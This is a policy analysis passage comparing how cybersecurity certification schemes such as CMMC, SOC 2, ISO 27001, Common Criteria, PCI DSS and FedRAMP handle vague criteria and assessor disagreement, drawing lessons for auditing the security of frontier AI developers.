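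The best evidence on trained judgement comes from hospital inspections. In 2013 and 2014, England's health regulator tried out inspections that relied on expert judgement within broad standards instead of a detailed checklist. In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) gave 286 of the inspectors ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports. The inspectors rated each as outstanding, good, requiring improvement or inadequate, and assigned it to one of five domains, such as safety or leadership.

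Individual inspectors' ratings were more consistent than the argument for criteria might suggest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle many raters) of about 0.79. Experienced people with broad standards can evidently tell a very good service from a very bad one. But alpha gives partial credit for ratings that are close but different, while a certificate depends on a single line between pass and fail. For one extract, 51% of inspectors chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", so a hospital near that line would have got its result more or less by chance.

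Inspectors agreed much less about domains, with an alpha of about 0.34, and many complained that the categories were unclear. More experienced inspectors didn't reliably agree more, and for some extracts they disagreed more. Simulated groups of five deciding by majority vote agreed more than individuals, with an alpha of 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for domains. An AI assessment scheme could also use larger teams, although they cost more and AI security experts are scarce.

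Boyd and colleagues also cite evidence that a few broad standards may produce more agreement than many detailed ones, partly because inspectors can keep all of them in mind and discuss each one thoroughly. Nursing home inspections were highly reliable in Australia, while researchers found low reliability in the United States. In the Netherlands, inspectors using a highly structured form still interpreted its criteria very differently. These findings suggest that a longer standard is not automatically more consistent, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that assessors need shared criteria, because the Australian inspectors had those too.

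It probably matters more whether assessors can observe what a criterion refers to. *The Resident Assessment Instrument-Minimum Data Set 2.0 quality indicators*, a review of research on a standard nursing home questionnaire, describes a study of 22 indicators derived from it. Average kappa ranged from 0.23 for "little or no activity" to 0.87, and was above 0.8 for tube feeding and low body mass index. Raters can see whether a resident has a feeding tube, but they have to decide for themselves how little activity is "little".

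Assessors in the Pentagon's programme have all passed its vetting, but they disagree about how much evidence to collect. In *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments*, Therrien and Hastings (2026) asked them what share of accounts or systems they would check at an organisation with 200 users at four locations that claimed to meet every access control requirement. Answers ranged from 1–3% to 95–100%. If ten of the 200 accounts had improper access, an assessor who checked two accounts would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one of the ten, while an assessor who checked 190 would almost certainly do so.

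Inexperience does not explain this, since ten of the 17 respondents had done more than ten of these assessments. Twelve of the 17 worked for firms that gave them no sampling method. The group was small and self-selected, and 11 respondents did not think that unclear sampling had caused problems in their assessments. Even so, such a wide range of answers to one question is hard to dismiss. Most respondents wanted common guidance, although they generally opposed a fixed percentage.

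### Shopping for an assessor

Random disagreement between assessors is made worse by the fact that companies usually choose their own assessors and can take advantage of it. Suppose a company's security is inadequate and each of five accredited assessors independently has a 20% chance of passing it anyway. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so a company that keeps trying until it gets a pass has about a 67% chance of succeeding.

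This assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent. If all five interpreted the standard identically and had the same evidence, they would all pass the company or all fail it, so shopping around would leave the chance of a wrongful pass at 20%. Real assessors fall somewhere in between. With two assessors, the chance of at least one wrongful pass is 36% if their mistakes are independent and 28% if the correlation between them is 0.5. Clear criteria help by making assessors' judgments more alike, and they should also make each mistake less likely. If each assessor's chance of a wrongful pass fell from 20% to 2%, a company that tried five independent assessors would get a pass only about 10% of the time.

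In another respect, the calculation is too optimistic. A company can ask each firm in advance how it interprets the difficult clauses and hire the most lenient one, without paying for five assessments. A lenient assessor can then win business without anyone behaving dishonestly. Ferreira and colleagues report a similar criticism of Common Criteria, where vendors choose their own laboratory and may pick one that is cheaper, faster or less thorough.

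An accreditation body could in theory expel assessors who are too lenient, but it would have to show that Assessor A should have failed the company, and A would reply that the word "appropriate" allowed a pass. Accreditation bodies therefore need criteria as much as assessors do. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists standard audit criteria among the possible safeguards of auditor independence, along with limits on selling other services to the same client. Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the terms on which companies engage auditors. Requiring companies to disclose every assessment they commission would also help, because customers could then see the four failures as well as the pass.

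### What AI assessors still lack

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, compares security regimes in American industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. It identifies four elements that a regime needs: capable leadership, security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. The requirements supply the criteria for verification. The paper notes that where a standard is flexible, auditors judge subjectively how much security is enough.

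Their cases also show that criteria are useless without competent checking. American health care providers had security rules for patient data, but in the early years the government mostly let them assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. In the payment card industry, some of the scanning tools used to check compliance missed known vulnerabilities, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Accreditation is a reasonable remedy for bad scanners, so it is still worth having alongside criteria.

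For AI, the criteria are the weaker part. Mitch and colleagues considered AI security standards underdeveloped and found that AI companies pieced together their security frameworks from various sources. They regard widely accepted technical standards as essential to any future regime, and even the strictest of their four governance models would draw on NIST standards that did not yet exist. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes a similar gap in safety testing, where assessors may design their studies inconsistently without technical standards for testing frontier models' capabilities. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published AI audits, found that most had no external, independent auditor and that many also did not systematically follow a standard.

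Mitch and colleagues also looked for gaps one safeguard at a time. They took the 126 measures that an earlier RAND report had recommended for protecting model weights against increasingly capable attackers, and compared them with five existing sets of security standards and guidance, including NIST's main catalogue of controls and the payment card standard. Several of the measures had no explicit standard in any of the five. These included monitoring how people and programs interact with the weights, vetting a company's investors, and having a team periodically try to steal the weights. An accredited assessor could confirm that a developer had hired such a team, but would have had to decide alone what result should count as a failure.

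## How US defence contractor certification dealt with ambiguity

The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) gives assessors 110 written requirements, 320 objectives beneath them and a fixed scoring method, but assessors and contractors still disagree about what parts of it mean. In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended its plan to make outside assessment compulsory for many contractors, after complaints about the cost.

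### Why the Pentagon stopped relying on self-assessment

Defence contractors that handle sensitive material known as controlled unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. For years the Pentagon mostly relied on contractors' own assessments of whether they did, as the Department of Defense (2024) acknowledged when it published the final CMMC rule. Each contractor scored itself out of 110 and reported the result. By then, government assessors had checked only 357 organisations, while the department estimated that 8,350 medium and large ones would need an outside assessment.

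A company that wants a contract has a reason to score itself generously. In a letter to the Pentagon, Cyber AB (2026) argues that contractors misreported their compliance even though false claims to the government carry legal penalties. The letter gives no figures, and Cyber AB, as the programme's accreditation body, would have little to do if self-assessment returned. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is unflattering: Cyber AB had to meet the same requirements, and it reports that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside checks that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since IT staff must report faults to bosses who may hold those faults against them.

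The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) describes a similar case. In December 2022, the government assessed a firm that had applied to become a CMMC assessor. The firm presumably thought it was ready, but it failed 23 of the 110 requirements, including one that depended on risk assessments it had never carried out.

The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to move away from self-attestation. It issued a first version in 2020, received about 750 public comments, and announced a revised version in 2021. The final rule took effect in December 2024 and has three levels. At Level 1, contractors with less sensitive information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers all 110, and the contract specifies whether the contractor may assess itself or must hire an authorised firm. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical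 programmes, and government assessors carry out the assessments. Self-assessments became a condition of some contracts in November 2025, and Level 2 assessments by authorised firms were due to follow a year later.

### How a Level 2 assessment works

The contractor first writes a system security plan describing its systems and how it meets each requirement. The assessor then checks the 320 objectives, which are the determination statements in NIST's 2018 guide. A contractor that fails one objective normally fails the whole requirement it belongs to.

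The contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it fails. The rule in the eCFR assigns the values as follows.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Reason for the value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Failure could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of controlled information |
| 3 | 14 | Failure has a specific and confined effect |
| 1 | 51 | Failure has a limited or indirect effect |
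| 3 or 5 | 2 | Partial credit is possible, for login checks that use more than a password and for encryption |
| None | 1 | The security plan, without which the assessor cannot complete the assessment |

The lowest possible score is therefore −203. A contractor that meets every requirement receives a final certificate, which lasts three years if a senior company official affirms each year that the contractor still complies.

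A contractor that scores at least 88 points, 80% of the total, can receive a conditional certificate if every requirement it fails is worth only one point. There is an exception for encryption that works but lacks government validation. Five of the one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must also be met before a conditional certificate is issued. So a company that fails 20 of the other one-point requirements and scores 90 can get a conditional certificate, while a company that fails one five-point requirement and scores 105 cannot. The second company may complain that this is unfair, but its assessor cannot negotiate the result.

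A company with a conditional certificate has 180 days to fix the faults and have an assessor confirm the fixes. If it misses the deadline, the certificate expires and the company cannot win new contracts that require one.

### Which systems are in scope

Before the assessment, the contractor sorts its equipment into five categories, which determine how much the assessor checks.

| Category | What belongs in it | What the assessor checks |
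|---|---|---|
| Controlled information assets | Anything that processes, stores or transmits controlled information | All Level 2 requirements |
| Security protection assets | Tools that protect the systems in scope | The requirements relevant to each tool |
| Contractor risk managed assets | Anything that can handle controlled information but is not intended to | The security plan, plus a limited check if something raises questions |
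| Specialised assets | Equipment that the contractor cannot fully secure, such as factory machinery | The security plan |
| Out-of-scope assets | Anything that cannot handle controlled information and does not protect systems that do | Nothing |

The third category causes the most difficulty. Suppose a salesperson's laptop is on the same network as the engineers' drawings, but company policy forbids sales staff from opening the drawings. The laptop can handle controlled information but isn't intended to. The assessor should not examine it if the plan is "sufficiently documented", and any limited check must not "materially increase" the length or cost of the assessment. The rule defines neither phrase, so one assessor could accept a one-page policy, while another could ask whether anyone has ever opened a drawing on the laptop.

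If a contractor moves controlled information to a separate system to be safe, it bears the cost of this uncertainty. Cyber AB did this with its own data and calls the Microsoft licences extremely expensive. If a contractor is less careful and the assessor accepts its paperwork, the government bears the risk that a thief will use the unchecked laptop to access the drawings.

At Level 3, the Pentagon settled the matter by treating such a laptop as a controlled information asset, regardless of the policy. It could do the same at Level 2, but many small companies would then have to secure far more equipment.

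The categories also depend on contractors knowing which information is controlled. US government agencies used more than 100 different markings for sensitive information before a 2010 presidential order that was supposed to standardise them. Contractors still complain about inconsistent marking, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Better wording in the CMMC rule would not solve this, because the inconsistency comes from the officials who mark the documents.

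### What counts as an equivalent cloud service

A contractor may keep controlled information with a cloud provider that either has at least "Moderate" approval from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, or meets "equivalent" requirements. The rule leaves the meaning of "equivalent" to Pentagon policy, set out in a 2023 memorandum. According to Cyber AB, the contractor must work through an extensive body of evidence to find out whether its provider qualifies. A small manufacturer is badly placed to review that much evidence.

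A contractor also has to decide whether the outside firm it uses for IT is a cloud provider. The rule defines cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources with little management effort. Many small companies pay an outside firm to run their IT, and some of what that firm does may fit the definition. If the firm is a cloud provider and handles controlled information, it needs FedRAMP approval or the equivalent. If it is not a cloud provider, the assessor examines its services as part of the contractor's own assessment. A contractor that classifies the firm wrongly may spend months preparing for the wrong checks.

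The memorandum dealt with the first question, at the contractor's expense. Cyber AB considers the guidance on the second insufficient. It also suggests accepting other evidence about cloud providers, such as SOC 2 reports with an appropriate scope. That would be cheaper, but it would require a definition of an appropriate scope.

### Values left undefined

The Pentagon settled one vague word in NIST's text, "periodically", by capping the interval at one year. At Level 3, it filled in many values itself. For example, a contractor must be able to deploy an incident response team within 24 hours and must run penetration tests at least once a year.

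Level 2 still leaves other values open. An assessor must treat a "temporary deficiency" as met if the contractor has documented it and is making progress on a fix, but the rule doesn't limit how long "temporary" can last. The contractor also chooses the "defined period" after which it must disable inactive accounts.

The inspector general's auditors watched government assessors examine three firms that wanted to become CMMC assessors, and disagreed with them about this last requirement. At the first firm where they disagreed, administrators "regularly monitored" accounts and disabled unused ones, but nobody had defined how long an account could be inactive before it was disabled. The government assessors passed the firm because it had only two employees and was unlikely to need the rule. The auditors replied that the requirement doesn't depend on the number of employees, and that the firm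 could grow.

The second firm disabled user accounts after 90 days but had no rule for group accounts, which several people share. The assessors passed it because they had long regarded group accounts as prohibited. The auditors found no such prohibition in NIST's text or the Pentagon's guidance and concluded that both firms should have failed.

The assessors' agency conceded the first case but disputed the second. It argued that the firm's cloud service did not allow group accounts, then said they were technically possible but would violate the provider's terms. The auditors asked for proof, received none before publication, and kept their finding. They also asked the Pentagon to mention group accounts explicitly in its assessment guide. The Pentagon's chief information officer declined because NIST's wording already covered groups, although the government's assessors had applied it differently.

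This is a very small test of agreement between assessors. The auditors reviewed 330 judgements, 110 for each of three firms, and agreed with all but two, a rate above 99%. Yet they would have reversed the overall result for two of the three firms, because an applicant fails if it misses a single requirement. The true rate of agreement may be lower, since the auditors accompanied the assessors and heard their reasoning. An ordinary contractor would have lost only one point for the same fault and could have repaired it within 180 days under a conditional certificate, so such disagreements have less effect on ordinary contractors.

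### Who has the final say

A contractor that disputes a finding can offer more evidence for up to ten business days after the active part of the assessment, if the assessor has not yet delivered the report. It can then appeal to the assessor firm or Cyber AB. But the Pentagon can order its own assessment of any certified contractor, and that result overrides the certificate. A contractor could therefore win its appeal and still lose its eligibility for new contracts because government assessors interpret the requirement differently. The Pentagon's chief information officer can also rule that an alternative safeguard is as effective as the required one, and assessors must accept that ruling unless the contractor's systems have changed.

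These powers settle individual cases, but other companies may not learn how a requirement was interpreted. Assessor firms must upload appeals and their results to a government database that only authorised users can open. If Cyber AB decides that a one-page policy is sufficient documentation, the next contractor may never hear of it. The Pentagon could publish such decisions without the companies' names, which would be an easy way to improve the standard in practice.

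Government assessments had no formal appeals process until November 2023. In March 2023, the applicant that failed 23 requirements asked how to appeal, and the assessors improvised a procedure. They asked for supporting documents, received only a list of disputed findings, and upheld the result. The rule now gives an organisation 21 days to appeal against a government assessment.

### The inspector general's audit

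The DoD Inspector General conducted its audit mainly to check how firms became authorised assessors. Between September 2023 and September 2024, the auditors reviewed the applications of 11 of the 48 authorised firms and interviewed officials. They also planned to watch four government assessments of applicants, but the government postponed one because the applicant had misinterpreted the requirements.

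A firm had to meet 12 conditions, and the auditors were satisfied with how officials had checked ten of them. Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two of the 11 firms, and suspected that it had lost the documents when it changed computer systems. At four firms it had not verified that the quality control lead was certified. Pentagon officials had told Cyber AB about that condition but never put it in writing, and Cyber AB didn't strictly enforce it because it thought the leads didn't need technical skills.

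Cyber AB's weakest check was whether certified people worked for a firm. It asked for their business email addresses and checked whether these matched the firm's usual format, so a former employee whose account was still open would have passed. Cyber AB had relied on this method for an assessor at seven firms and a quality control lead at ten.

The auditors blamed the Pentagon for having no process to verify Cyber AB's work. The department planned to rely on ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, but Cyber AB did not have to comply with it until December 2026 at the earliest. When the auditors published their report, one of their ten recommendations was closed, four were agreed to but unfinished, and five were unresolved.

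The findings show careless administration in a programme that was still preparing to launch, but not that any of the 11 firms was incompetent. The auditors did not review assessments of ordinary contractors. The final rule has since put the quality control condition in writing.

### The 2026 reform debate

Contractors' main complaints in 2026 were about money and time. In ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, the consultant Trey Hodgkins said that many small businesses paid $50,000 to $100,000 for assessments and help preparing for them. He gave the example of a supplier that makes a couple of tank parts and earns about $150,000 a year. Even $50,000 would be a third of its revenue. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, criticised the programme's "check the box" approach and wanted the Pentagon to offer penetration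 tests and practical help instead.

Reports of long waits were more disputed. Redspin, a firm that assesses contractors, said in May 2026 that its next opening was around November. It said that booking six to ten months ahead was normal and gave contractors time to prepare. Redspin has an interest in saying so, but a consultant whose company does not assess contractors agreed that the waits were not excessive.

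In July the Pentagon halted the outside assessments that were due to become compulsory in November and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors still had to meet the security requirements and assess themselves. The Pentagon also asked companies, through a request for information, what cost them most, which controls reduced risk and which added burden for little benefit.

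Cyber AB replied in August that third-party certification was the Pentagon's only workable option, because self-assessment had failed and government inspectors could not cover enough companies. About 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, well above the 808 assessments the Pentagon had forecast for the first two years. Cyber AB also noted that about 80% of assessor firms are small businesses that had met the same 110 requirements. But those firms sell security expertise, so their success is weak evidence that a machine shop can afford to comply.

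The argument also leaves out combined approaches, such as self-assessment backed by random government inspections and heavy penalties. If the government inspected as rarely as it has so far, the penalties would have to be very heavy.

Cyber AB attributes most of the expense to the security requirements rather than the assessments, but concedes that unclear requirements add to the cost. Because nobody had specified how detailed its documents should be, it spent many hours revising them, and it adopted wording it had been strongly advised to use in order to pass. Clearer instructions could therefore make the programme cheaper as well as more consistent. Cyber AB's proposals include smaller assessment teams, credit for other accredited certificates, and partial reassessments when a contractor changes its network. Significant changes currently require a full reassessment, which discourages contractors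 from improving their security.

SC Media reported that the Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause, which is unsurprising because many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Some also wanted looser requirements. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexibility on behalf of universities (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). Flexible requirements might suit a university laboratory better, but they would also give assessors more to disagree about.

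By late October the Pentagon's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026). The pause has continued, and a Florida assessor firm has sued the Pentagon for imposing it without public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and government-led evaluations, much as it did before CMMC.

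## What other cybersecurity schemes leave to the assessor or the company

CMMC gives the contractor and its assessor a fixed list to work from. Other cybersecurity schemes leave more decisions to the company, the assessor, or both. Five widely used ones differ mainly in who decides what the assessor tests.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who decides what the assessor tests |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Service companies, such as software firms | Management lists its own controls, and the auditor designs the tests |
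| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | The company selects controls and justifies what it leaves out |
| Common Criteria | IT products | Once mainly the vendor, now often the writers of a shared profile |
| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle payment cards | The card industry's council, which publishes test procedures |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services sold to the US government | Once mainly FedRAMP, and since 2026 increasingly the cloud provider |

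### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for SOC 2. Every report covers security, and management can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. The criteria are broad enough to fit both a payroll service and a data centre. For example, one requires access controls that protect information from security events so that the company can meet its own objectives.

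Management describes the system and lists the controls it believes satisfy the criteria. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists each test with its result.

The AI developer with 120 idle accounts could list the control "A manager approves every account when its holder joins." The auditor would check a sample of accounts, find an approval for each and report no exceptions. The auditor should also ask whether approvals alone satisfy the criterion, but the criteria set no limit on how long an account can stay idle. A customer who reads the tests in a Type II report might notice that the auditor didn't check for idle accounts.

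ISO/IEC 27001 also leaves the first choices to the company, which defines the scope, assesses its risks, decides how much risk it will accept and selects controls to reduce the rest. But the company must then compare its selection with 93 reference controls in an annex to the 2022 edition and write a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it needs and justifies excluding any of the reference controls. A certification body reviews the documents, then checks whether the company does what they describe. The certificate lasts three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

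The company therefore has to explain any omissions from a list that someone else wrote, which SOC 2 does not require. The developer could not leave out reviews of access rights without explanation, because they are one of the 93 controls. It could still decide that a review every two years is enough for the risk it accepts. Outsiders usually see only the certificate, which gives the scope and identifies the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it.

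### The Delve allegations

Both schemes depend on an auditor who examines the evidence. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells software to automate compliance, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports (IANS, *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance*, 2026). The original post, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026), also alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and skipped major requirements while telling clients that they complied fully.

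The evidence reportedly came from a public spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an account by another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports that found conclusions already filled in. Inc. reported that Delve disputes the allegations and attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Templates could well explain why many companies describe their controls in the same words, but not why someone would write a test result before the auditor had done the test.

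If the allegations are true, vague criteria were at most a small part of the problem. Captain Compliance puts the price of a package as low as $6,000 to $15,000, far below what established auditors charge, and buyers wanted the reports to win business from larger companies. An auditor who skips the tests can do so however precisely they are written. Detailed criteria would mainly make forgery easier to detect. If every report had to include the access list exported from the company's systems, a forger would have to invent more and a customer could check more. IANS warns that the legal liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certifications.

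### Common Criteria

Common Criteria began in the 1990s as a way for several governments to accept each other's evaluations of IT products. A vendor writes a "security target", which describes the threats the product should withstand, the conditions in which customers will use it and the security functions it provides. A licensed laboratory then evaluates the product against that document. The best-known part of the result is an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A vendor could therefore earn a high level for a product that claimed to provide very little security.

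Windows 2000 is the standard example of how this misleads buyers. In 2002 it received a certificate at EAL4, a respectable level for a commercial product. The laboratory had evaluated it against a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only accidental or casual attempts to breach security. An office connected to the internet could not safely make those assumptions. The profile was clear and the laboratory may have done everything it should, but the certificate covered milder threats than most buyers were concerned about.

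The US National Security Agency wrote that profile, so a standard is not necessarily demanding just because vendors didn't write it. Profiles did improve consistency, though. A protection profile sets out the threats and requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls, and newer ones also specify test activities for the laboratory. Vendors still write security targets, but a target that follows a profile can no longer leave out the difficult parts. The policymaker who told Ferreira and colleagues that the scheme had to specify its test activities was describing this change.

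The American scheme now accepts only products that a laboratory has evaluated against an approved profile. Buyers can therefore compare two firewalls, but the vendor of a new type of product has to wait until someone writes a profile for it. Vendors can still shop for a lenient laboratory wherever the profile leaves room for judgement.

### PCI DSS

The payment card standard, PCI DSS, is the most prescriptive of the five schemes. A council set up by five card brands, including Visa and Mastercard, maintains it and prints test procedures beside each requirement. These specify which settings the assessor should examine, which records to read and whom to interview. Since version 4.0, published in 2022, a company can also take a "customised approach", which relies on judgement because the company designs its own control to meet the stated objective and the assessor devises the tests.

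Most merchants never meet such an assessor. According to Rahaman, Wang and Yao's *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), the card brands generally require an on-site audit only of businesses with millions of transactions a year. Smaller businesses fill in a questionnaire and pass a quarterly scan, in which a vendor's software probes their website from outside. The researchers counted 340 questions in the longest questionnaire for merchants and judged that a scanner could verify 31 of the answers. For the rest, the bank that handles the merchant's card payments has to trust the merchant.

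To test the scanners, Rahaman and colleagues built a working online shop and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of them from outside, and the council's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those. They then ordered scans from six vendors, four of them approved by the council, at prices from about $240 to $2,995 a year. After each scan, they fixed only what the vendor required and asked for another scan, until the shop passed.

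| Scanner | Approved by the council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws remaining when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4, which share technology | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six vendors certified a shop that still had serious flaws, for several reasons. Every scanner detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The council's guide for scanning vendors makes this an automatic failure, but only two vendors failed the shop for it, and the others reported it as a minor issue. The vendors already had a written rule and the evidence to apply it, so a more detailed standard would have made no difference in this case.

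Other failures were technical. None of the scanners detected that the shop let customers send their passwords over an unencrypted connection. This was poor work by the vendors, because the researchers' own simple tool could detect it. The scanners also all missed two flaws that let an attacker insert database commands through a login page. Such flaws are hard to find from outside, and only one of the four general-purpose website scanners that the researchers tried next found either of them. An assessor who could read the shop's source code would have had a much better chance.

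Rahaman and colleagues suspect that incentives are partly to blame, because a strict vendor may lose frustrated customers to a lenient one. The council makes vendors pass a practical test on a test website of its own before it approves them, which is more than most accreditation bodies do. It told the researchers that stopping vendors from gaming this test was one of its priorities. Yet the four approved vendors in the study left between 7 and 18 flaws in place. The study covered only six vendors, a small sample, and the results for the two unapproved ones should not count against the council.

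The researchers also ran gentler checks on 1,203 real websites that take card payments. Of these, 86% had at least one flaw that the merchant should have had to fix, and 59 sites exposed their databases to the internet. The 86% comes largely from one flaw, since 63% of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking whether anyone had altered them. The researchers had to assume that most of the sites had passed a scan. Some merchants may never have sent their bank a proper report, in which case the bank is at fault as well as the scanner.

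### FedRAMP before and after 2026

For most of its history, FedRAMP gave cloud providers a fixed baseline of NIST controls for each level of sensitivity and filled in many of the details that NIST leaves blank. This left assessors less room to disagree than under SOC 2, but the provider still hired and paid the assessor who checked its service against the baseline.

The investigative outlet ProPublica found that these arrangements failed in the case of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. In late 2024, government reviewers complained that Microsoft had not supplied proper security documentation, leaving them with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". ProPublica also reported that two outside assessors had recommended the service even though they could not examine all of it. FedRAMP authorised it anyway, with a kind of "buyer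 beware" notice to agencies, according to a passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quoted in *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security*.

The baseline was specific enough for the reviewers to know exactly what was missing. FedRAMP needed a rule that missing evidence means failure, like the one in NIST's assessment guides, and the will to apply it to a supplier the government depended on. The assessors also had poor incentives. In another dispute about Microsoft's government work, the assessment firm Kratos told ProPublica that its work determines "if security controls are documented accurately", but a weak control can be documented accurately too. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos compared Microsoft's part in the process to "leading the witness", though this is one person's account. A government spokesperson has defended FedRAMP and said that it now has stronger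 oversight.

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced new rules that become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. A new route to certification, called 20x, will replace the old one, which closes to new applicants in June 2027. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the programme has removed most of the values it had set under the old route and expects providers to define their own. It wants providers to compete on quality instead of "simply choosing the maximum supplied by FedRAMP". This is a fair criticism of fixed numbers, because few companies will choose 30 days if a standard allows 90.

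FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists the short outcome statements that applicants on the 20x route must satisfy. One requires passwordless login "when feasible", and another requires "appropriately secure" authentication for accounts used by software rather than people. A third requires the provider to limit each user or device to the resources it needs. Assessors A and B could still disagree about the 120 idle accounts under that indicator. The law firm Crowell & Moring concludes in *Time for a Change* that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods.

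FedRAMP has become stricter about evidence, however. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to establish whether a safeguard exists and whether it works. They must inspect the technology itself rather than simply review documents or screenshots. The amount of automated checking a provider needs depends on which of four classes it applies for (FedRAMP, 2026).

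| Class | Automated checks for each indicator | Assessment by a FedRAMP-recognised assessor |
|---|---|---|
| A | Optional | Optional |
| B | At least one, recommended | Required every year |
| C | At least two, required | Required every year |
| D | At least four, required | Required every year |

An automated check that compares every account with the login records each night could be far better than an assessor checking 25 accounts once a year. But the provider designs the checks and sets the limit they enforce, so a lax limit can pass, as it can when contractors fill in NIST's blanks. Requiring four checks instead of two doesn't solve this. A provider can also enter Class A with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past year, if it addresses seven of the indicators and some other rules, so weaknesses in that report can carry over.

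Comparing providers may also become harder, because FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment plan or report and offers no template for the assessor's overall summary. It does ask assessors, in guidance that accompanies its rules, to explain what they examined, how they examined it, and what failed or remained in dispute. An agency that reads these explanations carefully could learn more than it would from a simple pass, but one without the time will probably rely on the class, much as buyers of Windows 2000 relied on EAL4. The main 20x classes opened to applicants only at the end of August 2026, so it is too early to know how consistently assessors will apply the indicators.

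### Which faults more detail cures

More detailed standards would have helped little with the exposed database or GCC High, because in both cases people had found the problem and passed the company anyway. Detail can help more with faults in the standards themselves. Stevens and colleagues studied three American standards and sorted the 148 problems they found by cause.

| Cause | Tax data | Payment cards | Electric grid | Total |
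|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard leaves out steps or details needed for security | 27 | 29 | 20 | 76 |
| The wording allows different interpretations | 14 | 10 | 0 | 24 |
| Following the standard exposes data | 37 | 7 | 1 | 45 |
| Nobody can enforce the requirement | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 81 | 46 | 21 | 148 |

The first two causes account for 100 of the 148 problems, and more detail could fix many of those 100. The payment card standard, for instance, required companies to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests but set no deadline and did not specify who was responsible. One assessor told the researchers that companies often put off the repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A deadline would leave companies no excuse for this delay. In the electricity industry, the regulator fined Duke Energy $10 million for 127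 violations and blamed them partly on confusion over who was responsible for what. Specifying who is responsible would add almost no work to writing a standard.

A hundred is probably too high, though, because some of the "missing details" are bad choices rather than omissions. The researchers counted the card standard's reliance on antivirus software as a missing detail, but an exact update schedule would not stop attacks that the software cannot detect. The count also gives trivial and dangerous gaps the same weight. The card standard had far fewer problems per requirement than the other two (46 among 851, against 81 among 309 for tax data), but this is weak evidence for printed test procedures because the card standard splits its requirements into smaller pieces.

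Fixing the other 48 problems means changing the standard's requirements. The tax standard let an organisation stop protecting tax data if it replaced the data with identical information from another source. It also applied rules about guards and entry badges to people working from home, few of whom could follow them.

Detailed standards can even give companies a reason to be less secure. The card standard included extra checks for companies that used automated monitoring to detect unauthorised wireless devices, so a company could avoid the risk of failing those checks by not having the monitoring. Penalties can have a similar effect. The electricity regulator can fine a company up to $1 million a day, and it fines companies even for faults they report themselves. An expert who had helped to write the grid standards told the researchers that this discourages companies from looking for weaknesses.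 Lighter penalties for self-reported faults might change that, though better wording would not.

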